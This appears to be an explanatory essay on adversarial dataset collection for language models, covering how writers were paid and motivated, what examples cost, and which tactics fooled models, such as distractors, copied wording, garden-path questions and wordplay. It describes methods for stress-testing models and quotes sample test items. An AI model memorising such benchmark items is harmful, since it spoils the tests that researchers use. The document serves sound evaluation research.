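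The deductions look small beside the rewards. If a player who falsely claimed to have beaten the model kept the 13 points and lost only 2, they would net 11 points, compared with 3 for admitting that the model was right. As a second safeguard, the researchers kept no questions from workers who had 30 percent or more of theirs discarded.

The points influenced what people wrote. In the final dataset, 98 percent of questions use the suggested topic and 86 percent use the linking phrase. Players could also have earned points easily by looking up obscure facts online, such as "Lobsters taste with their feet". To prevent this, the researchers ran a web search for every question and removed 421 that closely matched the wording of a search result.

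While their game was already running, Talmor and colleagues added a chart of each player's success rate against the model, coloured red below 15 percent and green above 30 percent. The average success rate rose from 26.8 percent in the ten days before the change to 35 percent in the ten days after, although players earned no more per success than before.

Talmor and colleagues also began sending players daily notices about questions that validators had answered differently or that the researchers had thrown out, and introduced the 3-point penalty. Agreement between validators and players then rose by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions also became easier for models, and the accuracy of UNICORN, the strongest model tested, rose from 66 to almost 70 percent. The researchers think players became reluctant to write questions that validators might find too difficult.

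A large penalty has this effect in the invented example, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. The notices and the penalty began at the same time, and the researchers compared results before and after the change instead of randomly assigning players to different rules.

Retraining the target model had the opposite effect. The researchers retrained it five times during the game, and UNICORN's accuracy on new questions fell from 74 to 66 percent in that time. Retraining changes the incentives without changing the pay, because a trick that many players have used stops earning points once the model has learned from it. The writers in the DynaSent pilots who produced dozens of sentences beginning "They said it would be great" had no such reason to change tactics.

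### Requiring success or rewarding it

Researchers can also accept only examples that fool the model. AdversarialQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, used this rule. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) relaxed it by also accepting questions that the model answered correctly. They asked each worker for five questions about a passage and paid a bonus for each verified fooling example, which they describe as an incentive to try to beat the model. A comparison group wrote questions with no model to beat and no bonus.

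The bonus had a modest effect. Workers with a model to beat took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, against 57.2 seconds in the comparison group. The verified model error rate on their questions was 1.86 percent, against 0.63 percent. Bartolo and colleagues note that this time difference is smaller than in studies where writers must fool the model before they can submit.

The low error rate may explain why writers spent so little extra time. At 1.86 percent, a writer could expect one bonus for about every 54 questions, so writers had reason to submit a reasonable question and move on. The target was an unusually strong model, a version of the ELECTRA language model trained on earlier adversarial questions and on artificial ones. It led the Dynabench ranking when the study began. An earlier study had reported an error rate of 8.8 percent for a RoBERTa model. Bartolo and colleagues attribute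 the drop to the better model and to stricter checking.

A rule that accepts only successes would have made each writer keep trying until an example fooled the model. If researchers pay by the example, writers are not paid for the extra time this takes, and they are more tempted to submit something ambiguous after a long run of failures.

*WinoGAViL* (2022), a game about associations between words and images, gives players only one chance to trick the model. The model is there mainly to motivate players, and the designers wanted the data to depend less on the particular model used.

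### What a writing assistant changes

The study by Bartolo and colleagues mainly tested whether a second model could make adversarial writing less laborious. The model, a version of the text-generating language model BART, could suggest a question when a worker highlighted an answer in the passage. The worker could accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it.

The researchers varied how the system chose suggestions. It could offer the questions to which BART gave the highest probability, those on which the target model's confidence was lowest, or those for which the target model's answer overlapped least with the highlighted answer. In some settings, it also suggested the answer. They assigned workers to settings at random and collected 2,000 valid examples in each of twenty settings. The table shows six of these settings.

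| Setting | Median seconds per example | Verified error rate | Seconds per verified fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| Ordinary writing, suggested questions the target does badly on | 55.6 | 4.02% | 1,760 |
| Model to beat, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Model to beat, suggested questions the target does badly on | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
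| Model to beat, suggested answers and likely questions | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Model to beat, suggested answers and questions the target does badly on | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

In the best of these settings, a verified fooling example took about 11 minutes, compared with 81 minutes without the assistant. Most of the gain came from a higher success rate rather than faster writing. When the assistant offered difficult questions without suggesting answers, workers spent slightly longer on each example but succeeded more than three times as often.

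Bartolo and colleagues report a 37.4 percent speed-up and a more than fivefold increase in the error rate, but in different settings. The speed-up came when workers saw suggested answers and likely questions, and the error rate only tripled. The fivefold increase came when workers saw suggested answers and difficult questions, and they were 28 percent faster than workers without help.

The workers in the second row of the table had an assistant but no model to beat and no bonus. They still produced verified fooling examples at more than twice the rate of workers who had both but no assistant, which suggests that a good starting point helped more than the money. The exact ratio is uncertain because both rates are low. An error rate of 1.86 percent is fewer than 40 examples out of 2,000.

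When writers use the assistant, a high success rate is only partly evidence of their ingenuity. If the system chooses a question because the target model does badly on it, a program has already found a possible weakness, and the worker checks that the question is sound and repairs it if necessary. Workers asked for fewer than one suggestion per example on average, though, so they must have written some questions entirely by themselves.

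The settings with the most fooling examples did not always produce the best training data. On a test of questions that people had written to fool BERT, a model trained on data from the setting with a 9.46 percent fooling rate scored 36.2, while one trained on data from the setting with a 5.63 percent rate scored 40.3. A model trained on data collected without the assistant scored 34.2. Paying writers for each fooling example therefore may not produce the data that helps the next model most.

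### What an example costs

Kiela and colleagues report that writing and checking one example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, both of which were written without a model to fool. The figures come from private communications with the people who built the datasets, and those for SNLI and MultiNLI cover only the examples that other workers had checked.

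Only 9.5 percent of the examples in Adversarial NLI were verified fooling examples. If the average of one dollar per example covers everything that writers submitted, each verified fooling example cost about $10.50. The examples that the model got right were still useful, because they also went into the training set, but anyone who wants a test made up only of verified fooling examples would need to budget for the higher figure.

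Kiela and colleagues expect costs to rise as models improve and writers fail more often to fool them. They argue that the extra expense could still be worth it if adversarial datasets stay useful longer than ordinary ones.

Collecting questions through a game may cost more than the reported figures suggest. Talmor and colleagues give an average total cost of $0.17 per question for CommonsenseQA 2.0, about half the $0.33 for its predecessor. But players wrote 144,682 questions, and the researchers kept 14,343. In an average session of 18 minutes, a player wrote about 32 questions, beat the model with 12 of them, and checked 26 questions by other people for 2 points each. A player who used both suggested phrases every time and lost no points would have earned just under $4, or about 12 cents per question written. The $0.17 therefore seems to be the cost per question written rather than per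 question kept. If so, each question in the final dataset cost about $1.70, more than an example in Adversarial NLI.

### Recognition and prizes

Dynabench is open to volunteers as well as paid workers. Its designers hoped that language enthusiasts would enjoy a high place on a public ranking of people who had fooled the models, and they also planned to award badges. Kiela and colleagues suggest that having a model to play against may itself encourage people to write better examples, but they did not test this separately from pay.

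An enjoyable task can attract many people, but not all of them will write useful examples. CommonsenseQA 2.0 drew 2,537 players, about 30 times as many as had worked on its predecessor, and their comments were mostly positive. Only 351 of them contributed to the final dataset, and 55 people wrote more than 85 percent of it. Talmor and colleagues see this as an advantage because the large pool let them choose the players who were best at beating the model. However, the dataset mostly reflects the habits of those 55 people.

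To get specialist knowledge, researchers need to attract people who don't work on Mechanical Turk. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from experts in dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. They offered prize money and academic credit, and the paper lists hundreds of contributors. Being on that list may motivate a researcher more than a crowdworker's bonus would.

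Before an expert could submit a question, the system tried it on several leading language models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training gave feedback on the questions that passed, and the organisers and expert reviewers then decided which to approve. After releasing the questions, the organisers invited the public to report mistakes.

At first, leading models had low accuracy on the exam and were badly overconfident, with calibration errors (the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy) above 70 percent. Phan and colleagues present the low scores as a sign of how far models were from human experts, but the scores are partly a result of the entry requirement, which removed the questions that models of the time could answer. Models will start with low accuracy on a set filtered this way even if they can answer many other expert questions.

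The requirement also lets in questions with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers correctly will appear to have failed. Reviewers have to catch these, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Whether pay can backfire

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that relying on money alone can make the data worse. This challenges the assumption behind most of the schemes described so far, that a better-designed reward will produce better examples. The paper draws on a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some expected a reward, some received one unexpectedly and others received none. The children who had expected a reward later spent less time drawing by choice, and judges rated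 their drawings slightly lower.

Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who draws for a prize comes to think of drawing as something done for prizes. Another is that a reward makes an activity feel less like a free choice. Santy and colleagues think something similar happens on crowdwork platforms. As workers lose interest, researchers add bonuses and tighten controls, and workers respond by looking for the quickest way to get paid. Splitting the work into tiny repetitive tasks makes this worse.

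Some of the behaviour Santy and colleagues describe also occurs in adversarial writing. The workers in *Beat the Machine* who submitted random addresses were looking for the quickest way to get paid. Santy and colleagues also cite 2023 studies in which crowdworkers handed their tasks to language models. If writers do this when they are supposed to be fooling a model, they have something like the writing assistant in *Models in the Loop*, but the researchers don't know about it and may credit people with tactics that a language model supplied.

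However, the case against pay is weaker than the evidence for these shortcuts. Santy and colleagues report no new experiment to support their argument, and they acknowledge earlier research in which higher pay led to more effort and better work. The children in the 1973 study already enjoyed drawing, whereas many crowdworkers would not write inference examples without pay, so these workers may have little enjoyment to lose. Cheating like that in *Beat the Machine* could also be a response to a badly designed reward, in which case better checking would reduce it.

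Their standard of quality also fits this work poorly. They define good data as data that reflect how people behave without artificial incentives. But a sentence someone writes to fool a model is artificial by design, and researchers want it because people seldom produce such sentences by accident.

Santy and colleagues recommend games as an alternative, since people play them by choice. They mention CommonsenseQA 2.0 as a small-scale success, but say they know of no game that has kept supplying machine-learning data over the long term. CommonsenseQA 2.0 also paid its players by the point, so its results can't show whether people would write good adversarial questions for enjoyment alone. The coloured chart is better evidence for their view, because players beat the model more often after the chart appeared, even though each success paid the same.

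## The range of tactics and how often each is used

The writers for Adversarial NLI could use any tactic that suited their context and label, so finding out which tactics worked required reading the examples one at a time. Williams, Thrush and Kiela developed a scheme of 40 tags for this purpose in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. One expert with ten years' training in linguistics spent several hundred hours applying it to all 3,200 examples in the development sets.

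Those sets contain only verified fooling examples, and nobody tagged the examples that the model got right, so the tags show which tactics succeeded but not how often writers tried them. If 40 percent of the successes involve numbers, writers may have tried numbers often and usually failed, or tried them rarely and usually succeeded.

The expert used a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the right label. For example, a biography full of dates did not count as numerical if the hypothesis was about the subject's brother. The tags are therefore more informative than an automatic count of texts containing numbers, but they depend on the expert's judgement.

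### Five types of inference

The scheme has five main types, each with several subtypes. Nie and colleagues had already tried the main types on smaller samples. An earlier version of the paper (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) includes an example of almost every tag.

**Numerical** examples require the reader to work with dates, ages, quantities or positions in a sequence. One context gives the cricketer John Barnard's dates as 6 July 1794 to 17 November 1878, and the writer claimed that he died before his fifth birthday. The statement is false, but the model labelled it undetermined. In another context, a novel is set in the 17th century, and the writer claimed that it was set in "the mid 1600s". The model labelled this true, although the context doesn't specify which part of the century. Other numerical examples use no figures from the context. One context names Mark Leiter and Jonathan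 Spector as founders of the Demand Institute, and the writer stated that two men had founded it. To see that this is true, the reader has to count the names and recognise them as men's.

**Basic** examples depend on ordinary vocabulary and logic, including synonyms, comparisons, negation, idioms and words such as "and" and "or". In one example, a golfing guide recommends aiming for the upslope because putts from there are easier than downhill ones, and the writer's hypothesis was that upslope putts are simple. The correct label is undetermined, since the easier of two putts may still be hard, but the model labelled it true. The name "basic" refers to the kind of inference, not to how easy the model found it.

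In **reference** examples, the reader has to work out who or what an expression refers to. One context describes a tutor called Tim who could not get through to his latest student and had to give up on "him". The writer stated that Tim eventually gave up on "her". The model labelled this true, apparently missing the changed pronoun. This type also covers family relationships and facts about names.

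**Tricky** examples rely on word order, what a speaker implies, foreign languages or wordplay. One context explains that linguistics studies language form, language meaning and language in context. The writer claimed that it studies only form and meaning, which is false, but the model labelled the claim undetermined. Another writer used wordplay on a passage about the wrestling show *Raw*, stating that "Raw is not an anagram of war". This is false regardless of what the passage says, but the model labelled it true. A third writer rearranged the initials of Margaret Astrid Lindholm Ogden to make "loam".

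Wordplay may work because language models process text as words or pieces of words, without direct access to the letters inside them. It accounted for 2.0 percent of examples in the first round and between 5 and 6 percent in each of the later two. In 2020, Williams and colleagues tested mostly smaller models and found that wordplay was the hardest kind of tricky example. In their 2022 version, they tested larger models and listed wordplay among the rare subtypes that models handled fairly well.

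**Reasoning** examples require something that neither the context nor the hypothesis supplies, such as a common fact, a judgement of what is plausible, or knowledge that one place lies inside another. In one example, the context says that a dance fitness programme began in Los Angeles, and the hypothesis says that it did not originate in a Latin American country. The hypothesis is true, but the model labelled it false.

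The table gives the share of examples with each type of tag.

| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 32.4% |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 41.5% |
| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 27.9% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 61.8% |

The columns add up to between 185 and 201 percent because the types overlap, and an average example belongs to about two of them. One context describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. A writer working in 2019 stated that "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", which was true if the name covered both films. The example is tagged as numerical, basic, tricky and reasoning. To solve it, a reader has to know the current year, subtract the release dates from it, and notice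 that one name refers to two films. The tags can't show which of these steps the model failed at.

Williams and colleagues conclude that numerical and common-sense reasoning are the most prevalent kinds, but for numerical reasoning this is true only in the first round. Basic inferences were slightly more common than numerical reasoning in the second round and more than twice as common in the third.

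Reasoning is the most common tag in every round, partly because of the labels researchers assigned. About a third of the examples carry each label, and in every round 30 or 31 percent of all examples were both undetermined and tagged as reasoning. So at least nine in ten undetermined examples have the tag. This makes sense, because deciding that a text leaves a question open often means judging how likely the statement is. If the researchers had asked only for true and false statements, reasoning would probably have been much less common. Numbers were more useful for the other two labels. In the first round, 18.6 percent of all examples were false and numerical and 15.2 percent were true and numerical, but only 7.0 percent were undetermined and numerical.

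The expert also marked imperfections, such as spelling mistakes, in 12 to 16 percent of examples. She disagreed with the confirmed label in 3.3 percent of examples in the first round and 2.2 percent in the third. The share of examples with more than one reasonable label rose from 2.8 to 7.6 percent.

### How far two experts agreed

To check whether the tags reflected one person's habits, a second expert tagged 300 of the examples again. The two agreed on 72 percent of decisions about the main types and 91 percent of decisions about the finer tags. For rare tags, chance agreement is much higher than the 50 percent baseline that Williams and colleagues compare these figures with. Two people who each use a tag on a random 3 percent of examples will agree about 94 percent of the time, almost always because neither used the tag.

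Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses the tag, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Williams and colleagues calculated it for 200 examples in the 2020 version. The experts agreed on the numerical tag in 85.9 percent of cases, compared with about 56 percent expected by chance, so kappa was 0.68. They agreed on the reasoning tag in 60.8 percent of cases, compared with about 53 percent expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.16. For the other main types, kappa was 0.45 for basic, 0.27 for reference and 0.25 for tricky. For wordplay, kappa was 0.18, even though the experts agreed 96 percent of the time.

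The first expert gave each example an average of 5.6 tags and the second gave 6.5, but they had fewer than three in common. Much of this disagreement probably arose because it is hard to list everything a reader needs, and each expert noticed things the other missed. The shares for numerical examples are the most reliable, while a change of a few points between rounds in the shares for reference or tricky examples means little. The 60 percent figure for reasoning could have been quite different if the second expert had tagged the whole collection.

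### Why numerical examples became rarer

The share of numerical examples fell from 40.8 to 20.3 percent, the largest change in the table. Williams and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to retraining. Later target models had learned from the earlier numerical examples, so writers fooled them less often with numbers and fewer such examples reached the development sets.

However, the third round also added texts from outside Wikipedia, which contain fewer dates. The paper's breakdown by source can be used to test this rival explanation. Numerical examples make up 39.7 percent of the examples written about Wikipedia texts, compared with 17.2 percent for news, 10.5 percent for instructions and 3.5 percent for fiction.

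The Wikipedia figure includes examples from the third round, yet it matches the average for the first two rounds, about 39.7 percent. If numbers had also stopped fooling the model on Wikipedia text in the third round, the figure would be lower than that average. The third round drew on six sources, and the published percentages suggest that each supplied about 200 examples. If so, about 80 of the Wikipedia examples from that round, or 40 percent, were numerical. With so few examples, this estimate could be off by about seven points in either direction, but it is still far above the 20 percent for the round as a whole.

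Retraining could still have made numerical tactics less effective if other tactics lost effectiveness at the same rate. The table below combines the shares with the verified error rates to estimate how many numerical and other examples fooled the model per 100 submitted. The estimates depend on the development sets being typical of all verified fooling examples.

| Round | Verified error rate | Numerical share | Numerical successes per 100 | Other successes per 100 |
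|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 40.8% | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 38.5% | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 3, Wikipedia part | 6.9% | about 40% | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Successful numerical attacks fell by 58 percent between the first two rounds, and other successful attacks fell by 54 percent. The second-round models were therefore harder to fool in general, and only slightly more so with numbers. They were also RoBERTa models instead of BERT, so the improvement can't all be due to retraining.

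Some evidence supports the retraining explanation. When Williams and colleagues tested one of the third round's target models on the second round's examples, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.50 on numerical examples and between 0.41 and 0.45 on the other four types. Its training seems to have helped most with numbers. But writers working from Wikipedia still kept the numerical share at about 40 percent. The new sources therefore explain most of the fall, and retraining may have added a little.

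The subtypes also suggest that the sources were responsible. The share of examples that depended on dates fell from 24.3 percent in the second round to 7.1 percent in the third, and the share that depended on names fell from 11.2 to 1.9 percent. Williams and colleagues attribute the fall in names to the change of sources. Counting, which doesn't require numbers in the text, stayed between 1.9 and 2.8 percent throughout. The word "born" appeared 65 times in the hypotheses of the first round, 51 times in the second and only 16 times in the third, although the third had 200 more examples.

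The share of basic examples rose by almost ten points between the first two rounds. All the texts in those rounds came from Wikipedia, so a change in sources can't explain that increase. The same calculation as before puts basic examples at about 42 percent of the third round's Wikipedia examples, almost the same as in the second round. Most of the further rise to 50.2 percent therefore came from the new texts, especially news, where 54.5 percent of examples were basic.

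Negation contributed to both increases, rising from 5.6 to 9.8 and then 15.8 percent. The count of the word "not" in hypotheses also rose, from 46 to 75 and then 131, so the trend doesn't depend only on the expert's judgement. Writers may have used negation more because the stronger targets in the second round made fewer mistakes of other kinds, but the data don't show whether this is the reason.

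A common tactic is not necessarily hard for models to learn. Williams and colleagues trained five newer models on all three rounds and tested them on the development sets. The best, a version of ALBERT, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples and 0.56 on tricky ones, although tricky examples were less common. Reference to people and things, negation and changes of word order also remained difficult, even though the data contained many examples of them.

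### How a team of linguists searched for tactics

Most crowdworkers discovered tactics by trying things and watching how the model responded, but a team from the University of Texas at Austin began with a list of them. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team prepared for a contest in extractive question answering. Each team wrote 100 questions on Dynabench, and the team whose questions had the highest verified error rate would win.

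The longhorns, who included linguists and computer scientists, listed features of language and kinds of reasoning that they expected to be difficult for a model. These included negation, ambiguous phrases, words such as "some" and "all", and arithmetic, among many others. The list also included other people's beliefs, since "Why does Maria think that Sandra is leaving?" may have a different answer from "Why is Sandra leaving?" Team members divided the list among themselves and tried each tactic on a small sample of questions. They recorded how often it fooled the model and how many passages allowed its use. To keep the contest fair, they ran these pilots before it started or after submitting their official questions.

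The model handled most of the listed tactics well. Only a few consistently fooled it more than half the time, and even those did not work for every question. Kovatchev and colleagues don't report separate error rates for the tactics, so the pilots can't be used to rank them.

The team suspected that the model was getting some answers right without understanding the questions, so they asked it questions unrelated to the passage. After a passage about Stephen Austin, who led settlers to Texas, they asked who had won the Golden Globe for Best Actor in 1997. The model answered "Stephen Austin". It seems to have picked the most prominent person in the passage because a "who" question needs a person as its answer. That guess will often be right when a short passage mentions only one or two people. The team therefore looked for passages with several possible answers of the right kind and sometimes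 skipped passages without them.

For their official questions, they chose numerical and temporal reasoning, complicated references, lists, common sense, distractors, and "garden path" questions, whose structure misleads the reader until the end. They reported an error rate of 62 percent, which put them first in the contest, though the organisers were still checking the results.

That rate is far higher than the 1.86 percent that Bartolo and colleagues reported for crowdworkers who tried to fool a model without a writing assistant. But the comparison exaggerates the value of expertise. The longhorns could skip unpromising passages and write several questions about good ones, their results had not yet been validated, and the target model may have been easier to fool.

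They also took much longer, spending 5 to 10 minutes per passage, while those crowdworkers spent about a minute per question. If the longhorns wrote one question per passage, a member working alone at the team's overall success rate would have needed 8 to 16 minutes for each fooling example, compared with about 81 minutes for the crowdworkers. But as many as ten people sometimes worked on a question together, and at the same success rate a group of ten would have used 81 to 161 minutes of people's time. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups succeeded more often, because each member had a different idea of how the model might go wrong, but they didn't measure the difference.

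### Dates, pronouns and lists

The team's example of temporal reasoning uses a passage about the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show that moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934, to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936, and later to two other venues. The question was "Which venue hosted the Opry on June 13, 1935?"

The passage doesn't mention June 1935. A reader has to put the moves in order, see that this date falls between October 1934 and June 1936, and assume that the show stayed at the Hillsboro Theatre until the next move. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle".

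Kovatchev and colleagues say that recognising "June 13" misled the model. That is plausible, but the question also requires reasoning about a period of time, and the model may have failed at that. Changing the date to March 3, 1935, which they don't report trying, would help separate the two explanations, because the answer would stay the same but the day and month would no longer match anything in the passage. If the model then answered correctly, the matching date was probably the problem.

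Their example of a complicated reference comes from a passage about Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. The four founders worried about how the school would select students "after their deaths", so Godric Gryffindor took off his hat and the founders gave it the knowledge to choose. The question was "The wizards who started Hogwarts were worried about whose death?"

A reader has to match "the wizards who started Hogwarts" with "the founders" and then decide whom "their" refers to. Grammatically, it could mean the students, but a school doesn't select students after they have died, so the answer is "the founders". The model answered "Godric Gryffindor", the name just after the pronoun.

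This error is milder than it looks. Gryffindor was one of the founders and was presumably worried about his own death too, so the model's answer is incomplete. But a score based on shared words gives it no credit, because "Godric Gryffindor" and "the founders" have no words in common.

Lists can cause a different problem, because the model may stop copying too early. One passage describes the composer Aaron Copland's excitement at being near the new French music of his day. It names Ravel, Roussel and Satie, then the group Les six, including its members Milhaud, Poulenc and Honegger. The next sentence adds that Webern, Berg and Bartók also impressed him. The question asked for the nine composers he was excited to be close to, and the model gave only the first three.

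The team's own answer is doubtful too. It runs from Ravel to Bartók, which gives nine names if Les six counts as one. But Les six had six members, so Ravel, Roussel, Satie and that group already make nine composers. On this reading, the answer should stop before Webern, whom the passage mentions separately. On either reading, the model left out most of the composers.

How often the team could use each tactic depended on the passage. Temporal questions were very successful but needed several dates attached to different events, which few passages had. Lists were also uncommon, and questions about references needed several people or things that a reader could confuse. The Adversarial NLI writers likewise had far fewer dates to work with when they moved from Wikipedia biographies to fiction. Garden-path questions suited a wider range of texts, but the model often answered them correctly. Distractors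 could be used widely and were among the most successful tactics. The team often combined them with other tactics, as it did when it chose June 13 for the question about the Opry.

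## Making the model focus on the wrong word

A writer using this tactic looks for a cue, a word or detail that the model treats as a sign of a particular answer. She then writes an example in which the cue suggests a wrong answer but a careful reader can still find the right one. In Meta AI's taco review, the cue is "stinks". Keeping the right answer clear is often the hardest part, because a detail that misleads a model may also mislead people.

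### Focus and attention weights

People often describe these errors by saying that the model paid attention to the wrong word. This can cause confusion, because attention also has a technical meaning in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with information from other words. The attention weight a_ij sets how much word i takes from word j:

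a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j ÷ √d) ÷ Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m ÷ √d)

q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two words. The better the lists match, the larger the weight. The sum covers every word m available to word i, so the weights for word i add up to 1.

A model computes many sets of these attention weights in every layer. A large weight shows that information passed from one word to another at one point in the network, but later steps may discard that information. A writer therefore can't tell from the weight whether changing the word would change the answer. She can find out by changing it and submitting the example again. The Quizbowl and Dynabench interfaces also displayed influential words by estimating their effect on the answer, without using attention weights.

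### Copied wording in the Kuiper-belt question

In the question-answering contest that the longhorns entered, one passage distinguished two kinds of dust belts around other stars: wide belts, with radii of over 50 AU, and narrow belts, with radii "of between 20 and 30 AU and relatively sharp boundaries". (One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.) The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius "of between 80 and 90 AU and relatively sharp boundaries". The model answered "narrow belts", but the belt is wide because its radius is over 50 AU.

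The question repeats the passage's description of narrow belts and changes only the numbers. A model that finds the most similar stretch of text and copies the answer beside it will choose "narrow belts" without comparing 80 with 50.

The question is not completely fair, however. The imagined belt has the radius of a wide belt but sharp boundaries, which the passage mentions only for narrow ones. A reader might also think that the belt stretches from 80 to 90 AU, which would make it 10 AU across, the same as a belt from 20 to 30 AU, and narrow in the everyday sense. Most people applying the passage's definition would probably still answer "wide". Leaving out the boundaries would have made the question clearer, but it would also have removed some of the copied wording that made it misleading.

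### Two shortcuts

Kovatchev and colleagues' nonsense questions also show how the model responds to copied wording. For one of them, they took a sentence about a computer game that the BBC had revived on its website for the first broadcast of a radio series called the Tertiary Phase. They kept the middle of the sentence and put "Tweedledum and Tweedledee" at both ends, which left a question with no meaning. The model answered "the Tertiary Phase", the words that follow the copied phrase in the passage.

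Kovatchev and colleagues infer that the model used two shortcuts: copying words near text that resembles the question, as it did here, and choosing a prominent item of the right type, as when it answered "Stephen Austin" to the question about the Golden Globe.

Questions without an answer show what the model does when it has nothing better to go on, and it may handle sensible questions differently. The Kuiper-belt error is better evidence on this point because the passage contained an answer and the model still followed the copied wording. Both shortcuts led to the same wrong answer in that case, since "narrow belts" is next to the copied words and is a type of belt.

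The sentences that Jia and Liang added to passages in 2017 exploit the same shortcuts automatically. Their sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean imitates the wording of the question about John Elway and offers another person as the answer. Jia and Liang could supply a rival answer for any passage because they could add text to it. The longhorns could not change the passages, so they could only put misleading wording in the question and hope that the passage already contained a suitable rival.

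### When there is nothing to confuse

Many passages contained no such competing answer. Most were short and simple, with few names, so the shortcuts often gave the right answer and made the model look better than it was. But in a passage that mentions ten people, a model that picks one at random will be right only 10 percent of the time.

Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that distractors worked best when the passage had many rival answers and the right answer was not the most prominent candidate. One example is a question about a director mentioned briefly in a passage about an actor. When the team could not find a rival, they reworded the question to make the shortcuts harder to use.

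### The garden-path question

A passage about the singer Buddy Holly's last flight names seven people, which gives a question writer plenty of possible wrong answers. In it, the singer Dion claims that Holly asked him, Valens and Richardson to join the flight. Until its last word, the longhorns' question seems to be about which person Holly approached along with Valens and Richardson, which would be Dion. The last word turns it into a question about who calls that person, so the correct answer is Holly, but the model answered "Dion".

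Kovatchev and colleagues attribute the error to the question's complex grammar. People find such sentences hard because they read the words in order and have to revise their first interpretation. But models for extractive question answering usually process all the words of a question together, so they don't necessarily have this difficulty. The model may have matched the long part of the question that describes Dion and given too little weight to the short part that reverses the roles. The team suspected that guessing by entity type in short passages also explained why the model often got other garden-path questions right.

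### Emotional words in reviews

Writers can fool a sentiment model with a strong emotional word that doesn't express their opinion. In the DynaSent collection, for example, the model labelled "This concept is really cool in name only" positive, but three of five validators called it negative. The model also labelled "Wow, it'd be super cool if you could join us" positive, while four of five validators chose neutral, since the sentence is only an invitation.

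Models make the same mistake on sentences that nobody wrote to fool them. Potts and colleagues searched Yelp reviews for difficult sentences and found "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" An earlier version of their model labelled it negative, presumably because of "mistaken", but four of five validators read it as praise.

The model did not always follow emotional words, though. It labelled "once upon a time the model made a super decision" neutral, although "super" points to the right answer and all five validators called it positive. A word that misleads the model can also leave readers unsure how positive a sentence is. Potts and colleagues required four of the five validators to agree for their development and test sets, which would exclude the sentence about the concept.

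### Irrelevant details in word problems

Researchers have also used distractors to test large general models on arithmetic. For example, a problem might be to find how many loaves a bakery sold if it sold 12 in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and 4 of them were slightly burnt. The answer is 27, but a model that tends to use every number in a problem may subtract 4.

Shi and colleagues built an early test of this kind, GSM-IC, in 2023. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that they added plausible but irrelevant sentences to GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and that models often gave wrong answers as a result. Mirzadeh and colleagues published a similar test, GSM-NoOp, in 2024. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), they found that an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent, and concluded that models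 solve such problems by matching patterns instead of reasoning. The 65 percent is the largest drop they observed, so it is a poor guide to how a typical model performed.

Some of the errors have another explanation. People normally mention a detail because it matters, so a reader may wonder whether the burnt loaves count as sold. *DIMSUM* (2025) criticises GSM-IC for this reason, noting that the mention of a brother's shoe size makes one problem awkward or even incoherent. A model that uses the shoe size is making a mistake, but it is also following a sensible expectation about how people write. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often people make the same mistake on the same problems.

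*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) examines the effect of adding more distractors. With m distractors, the error rate E roughly follows a power law, which has the form

E ≈ a × m^b

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b was larger for problems that required more steps. If b were 0.5, for example, four times as many distractors would double the errors, and if b were 1 they would quadruple them. The distractors caused mistakes in arithmetic as well as in the choice of steps. Such a steady relationship is hard to explain by a few badly worded problems, and it suggests that a writer who fails with one distractor could add more.

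The problem also occurs in languages other than English. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the strongest of the models it tested, changed their reasoning because of irrelevant details in school problems written in Bangla. The examples do not show how often these errors occurred.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question with a distractor spread widely among chatbot users. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since walking would leave the car at home, but many chatbots recommended walking because the distance is so short. Distance is a particularly strong distractor because it usually does matter when someone is choosing between walking and driving, unlike the number of burnt loaves, which has no bearing on how many a bakery sold.

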